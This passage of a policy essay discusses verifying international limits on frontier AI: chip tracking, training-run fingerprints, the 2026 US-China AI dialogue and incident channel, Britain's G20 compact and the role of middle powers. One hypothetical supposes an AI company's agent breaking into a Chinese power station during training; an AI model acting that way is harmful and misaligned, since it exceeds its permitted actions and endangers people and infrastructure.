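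Counting chips would show whether a country had enough for a secret project. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so inspectors could in principle track most chips from the factory. Current records are not nearly good enough for this. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough computing power for nine training runs the size of Grok 4's. For a reliable count, owners would have to declare their chips and let inspectors check them, and China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

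Checking what the chips have done is harder. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would later pick some fingerprints and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same weights. If a developer had secretly trained a forbidden model, its chips would hold fingerprints it could not explain.

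This method requires chips that a government cannot tamper with even if it holds them for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But engineers had yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

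China's mistrust of American chips is another obstacle to an agreement. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its H20 chips, which the company denied. China is unlikely to accept monitoring features that American companies designed to enforce export controls against it, so the two countries would probably have to develop any monitoring features together.

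Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would miss some dangerous work. Recursive self-improvement may depend on thousands of small experiments that look much like ordinary research. A fixed computing threshold would also become less useful as developers learned to build strong models with less computing power, and lowering it would bring many more companies and sites under inspection. For these problems, evaluators who work inside the companies may be more useful than satellites. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor arms control agreements, although each country would then have to trust that AI.

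### The employees' letter

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to pace frontier AI development. Fist and colleagues examined its claims and found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

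They were not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they described how it should work. Governments would set thresholds for when automated research was likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also wanted any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, a problem that conditional commitments are meant to solve.

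Fist and colleagues recommended developing verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement later. They also wanted a longer American lead, partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Starting on verification now is useful whether or not the risks turn out to be severe, because inspection methods take years to build and governments can't improvise them in a crisis.

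### The American-Chinese dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed.

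In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, American negotiators proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents. By the end of the visit, the two governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but their accounts of what they had agreed to differed.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
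| First session | Planned for November 2026 | Held in September 2026, during trade talks |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control |
| Global rules | Opposed to "globalist regulation" | A central role for the United Nations |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentioned only "artificial intelligence" and called the November session the "next round". China's commerce ministry had already announced the first round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

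If the talks ever produce a limit, the difference in names could affect which models it covers. American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a limit on it could apply to nearly every AI model, or to none that exists yet if the term kept its usual meaning.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Bessent described a specific agreement between the leaders on military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, a broader statement by Xi about what the countries should do together. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on guardrails for AI safety. This claim deserves little weight because neither Bessent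 nor Xinhua made it in the AsiaOne and Rediff reports.

The incident channel was also less settled than the September announcements suggested. On 10 November, Bessent said that the countries had agreed to establish it and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But after the Shenzhen meeting, the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only an agreement in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, and its scope and operation were still unclear. It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November session separately from the leaders' meeting.

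A working channel between the United States and China would be valuable even without any limit on AI. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station during training, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. Shared testing methods could also help the two countries define a measurable limit later. But nothing the two governments had announced by early December would require a developer in either country to slow down, and neither had offered inspections.

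The dispute over chips makes a larger bargain difficult. The American trade representative said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that keeping such subjects separate might improve the atmosphere. But separating them also removes a concession the United States could offer in return for Chinese limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced its new rule on renting chips abroad, and China threatened countermeasures.

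### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants a wider agreement through the G20. When the government confirmed in November 2025 that it would host the 2027 summit, it planned to focus on economic growth, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. In September 2026 Burnham told the United Nations that he would make AI central to the presidency and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). He now hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when they meet there on 27 and 28 November 2027.

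10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact. Humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, according to Byrne's transcript.

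Incident reporting and independent checks are the easiest parts for governments to turn into enforceable rules. Proving that humans can control a system is much harder. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A strict rule requiring such proof might therefore amount to a halt, which Burnham has not proposed.

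Independent checks would also need protection from the companies. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redactions may have protected legitimate secrets, but other governments can't rely on a check if they don't know what the company removed.

The White House accord might provide a starting point. The companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and they aim to have a board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones do not include sharing the auditors' findings with other countries. Britain could ask for the findings without asking Trump to accept a new regulator.

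Trump would find it hard to accept a new regulator. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*).

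Some British officials therefore favour two stages, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Countries would first agree on technical standards, which the companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of the standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, but officials did not expect a separate session on technology there. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expected detailed talks only in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Burnham's wish for safeguards before the Manchester summit.

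The government's favourite precedent is the 2009 London summit, chaired by Gordon Brown, where G20 countries pledged more than $1 trillion to stabilise the world economy. The financial crisis was already hurting every country at the summit, and governments could respond by spending money they controlled. In an AI agreement, other countries would be asking the United States to restrain a successful industry because of dangers that the US president doubts.

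### What middle powers could contribute

Middle powers could use their combined markets as leverage. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people between them, more than twice the population of the United States. If they all required the same tests before a model went on sale, a developer that refused would lose far more revenue than it would by withdrawing only from Britain. The rule could take effect only when countries representing an agreed share of the market had adopted it, so that no small country would risk being the only one to lose access to new models.

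Some other countries make things that frontier developers can't do without. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory in AI chips. Together with Taiwan, they could make monitoring features a condition of supplying parts and machines for new chips. This would help verify an agreement but do little about the millions of chips already in use. It would also require more unity than now exists. A new American measure to restrict China's access to chips has met opposition in the Netherlands, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

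Britain's main contribution would be expertise. Reuters reported that other governments became interested in working with the AI Security Institute after it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Britain has few frontier developers, the United States and China might each accept British inspectors more readily than each other's. But Britain is an American ally, so China might prefer inspectors from Singapore, Switzerland or the United Nations.

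The G7's record shows how hard it is to form a common position, even in a group made up mostly of middle powers. The G7 had produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, but at its June 2025 summit, leaders concentrated on prosperity and adoption and hardly discussed the most advanced models, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. China is also competing for influence over middle powers. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and offered to help developing countries build their abilities. A country such as India may find that more attractive than a compact that mostly restricts what others can build.

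### Whether only Washington and Beijing matter

Bessent calls the United States and China the "number one and the number two AI powers", and Segal's account of a bipolar AI world is the best published support for dealing only with them. The two countries have nearly all the leading developers and about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a limit that both accepted would bind almost every developer that matters. Two governments can also negotiate faster than twenty. Even Mint, an Indian newspaper, argued in September that the United States should lead the rule-making and that AI had to be part of Trump's talks with Xi.

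Vashistha argues for including other countries mainly on grounds of fairness, since people everywhere will live with technology that two countries build, test and govern. There is also a practical reason to include them, because the 18 per cent of computing power outside the United States and China is more than China has. Calculated roughly from the world total at the end of 2025, that share is about three million H100 equivalents, enough for some 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most of those chips are scattered and in use for other work, but Chinese companies already rent many of them in South-East Asia. If inspectors could visit Texas and Inner Mongolia but not Malaysia, developers could easily cheat by training models in Malaysia.

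Any limit on frontier training would require an agreement between the United States and China, and that agreement would soon need the cooperation of the countries that make and host the chips. Until the two governments agree, middle powers can prepare standards and inspection methods for them to adopt if an accident changes their minds.

### Whether concentration makes agreement easier

Concentration makes inspection much easier. Perhaps a dozen companies in two countries can train models near the frontier, and a few hundred inspectors could watch them closely. An agreement covering every AGI programme in the world would be almost impossible to police.

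Concentration also gives the leading country less reason to agree to limits. An equal limit on model capability would end the United States' lead once China reached the limit, and Bessent says that this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An unequal limit, such as Parrack's suggestion that the United States spend twice as much as China on AI research, would protect the lead, but China would have to accept second place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a similar ratio for battleships, which are easier to count than research spending would be. It allowed Japan three tons for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

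Open-weight models make an agreement harder to extend to countries that trail the United States in AI. Inspectors can watch an open-weight model's training as easily as a closed one's, but penalties can't undo the release of open weights. Chinese companies use open weights to win users abroad, and Xi promotes them to developing countries, so China would give up more than the United States if an agreement restricted their release. PitchBook analysts quoted in Mint argue that audits and slower development could also shut out open-weight start-ups that can't afford to comply.

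The two governments have a common interest here. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and a criminal with a downloaded model could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. A narrow agreement to test the most capable models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before releasing their weights would require less of China than a ban on open weights. The governments would have to agree before a dangerous model was released. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the frontier, so negotiators would have little time after the danger first appeared in a closed model.
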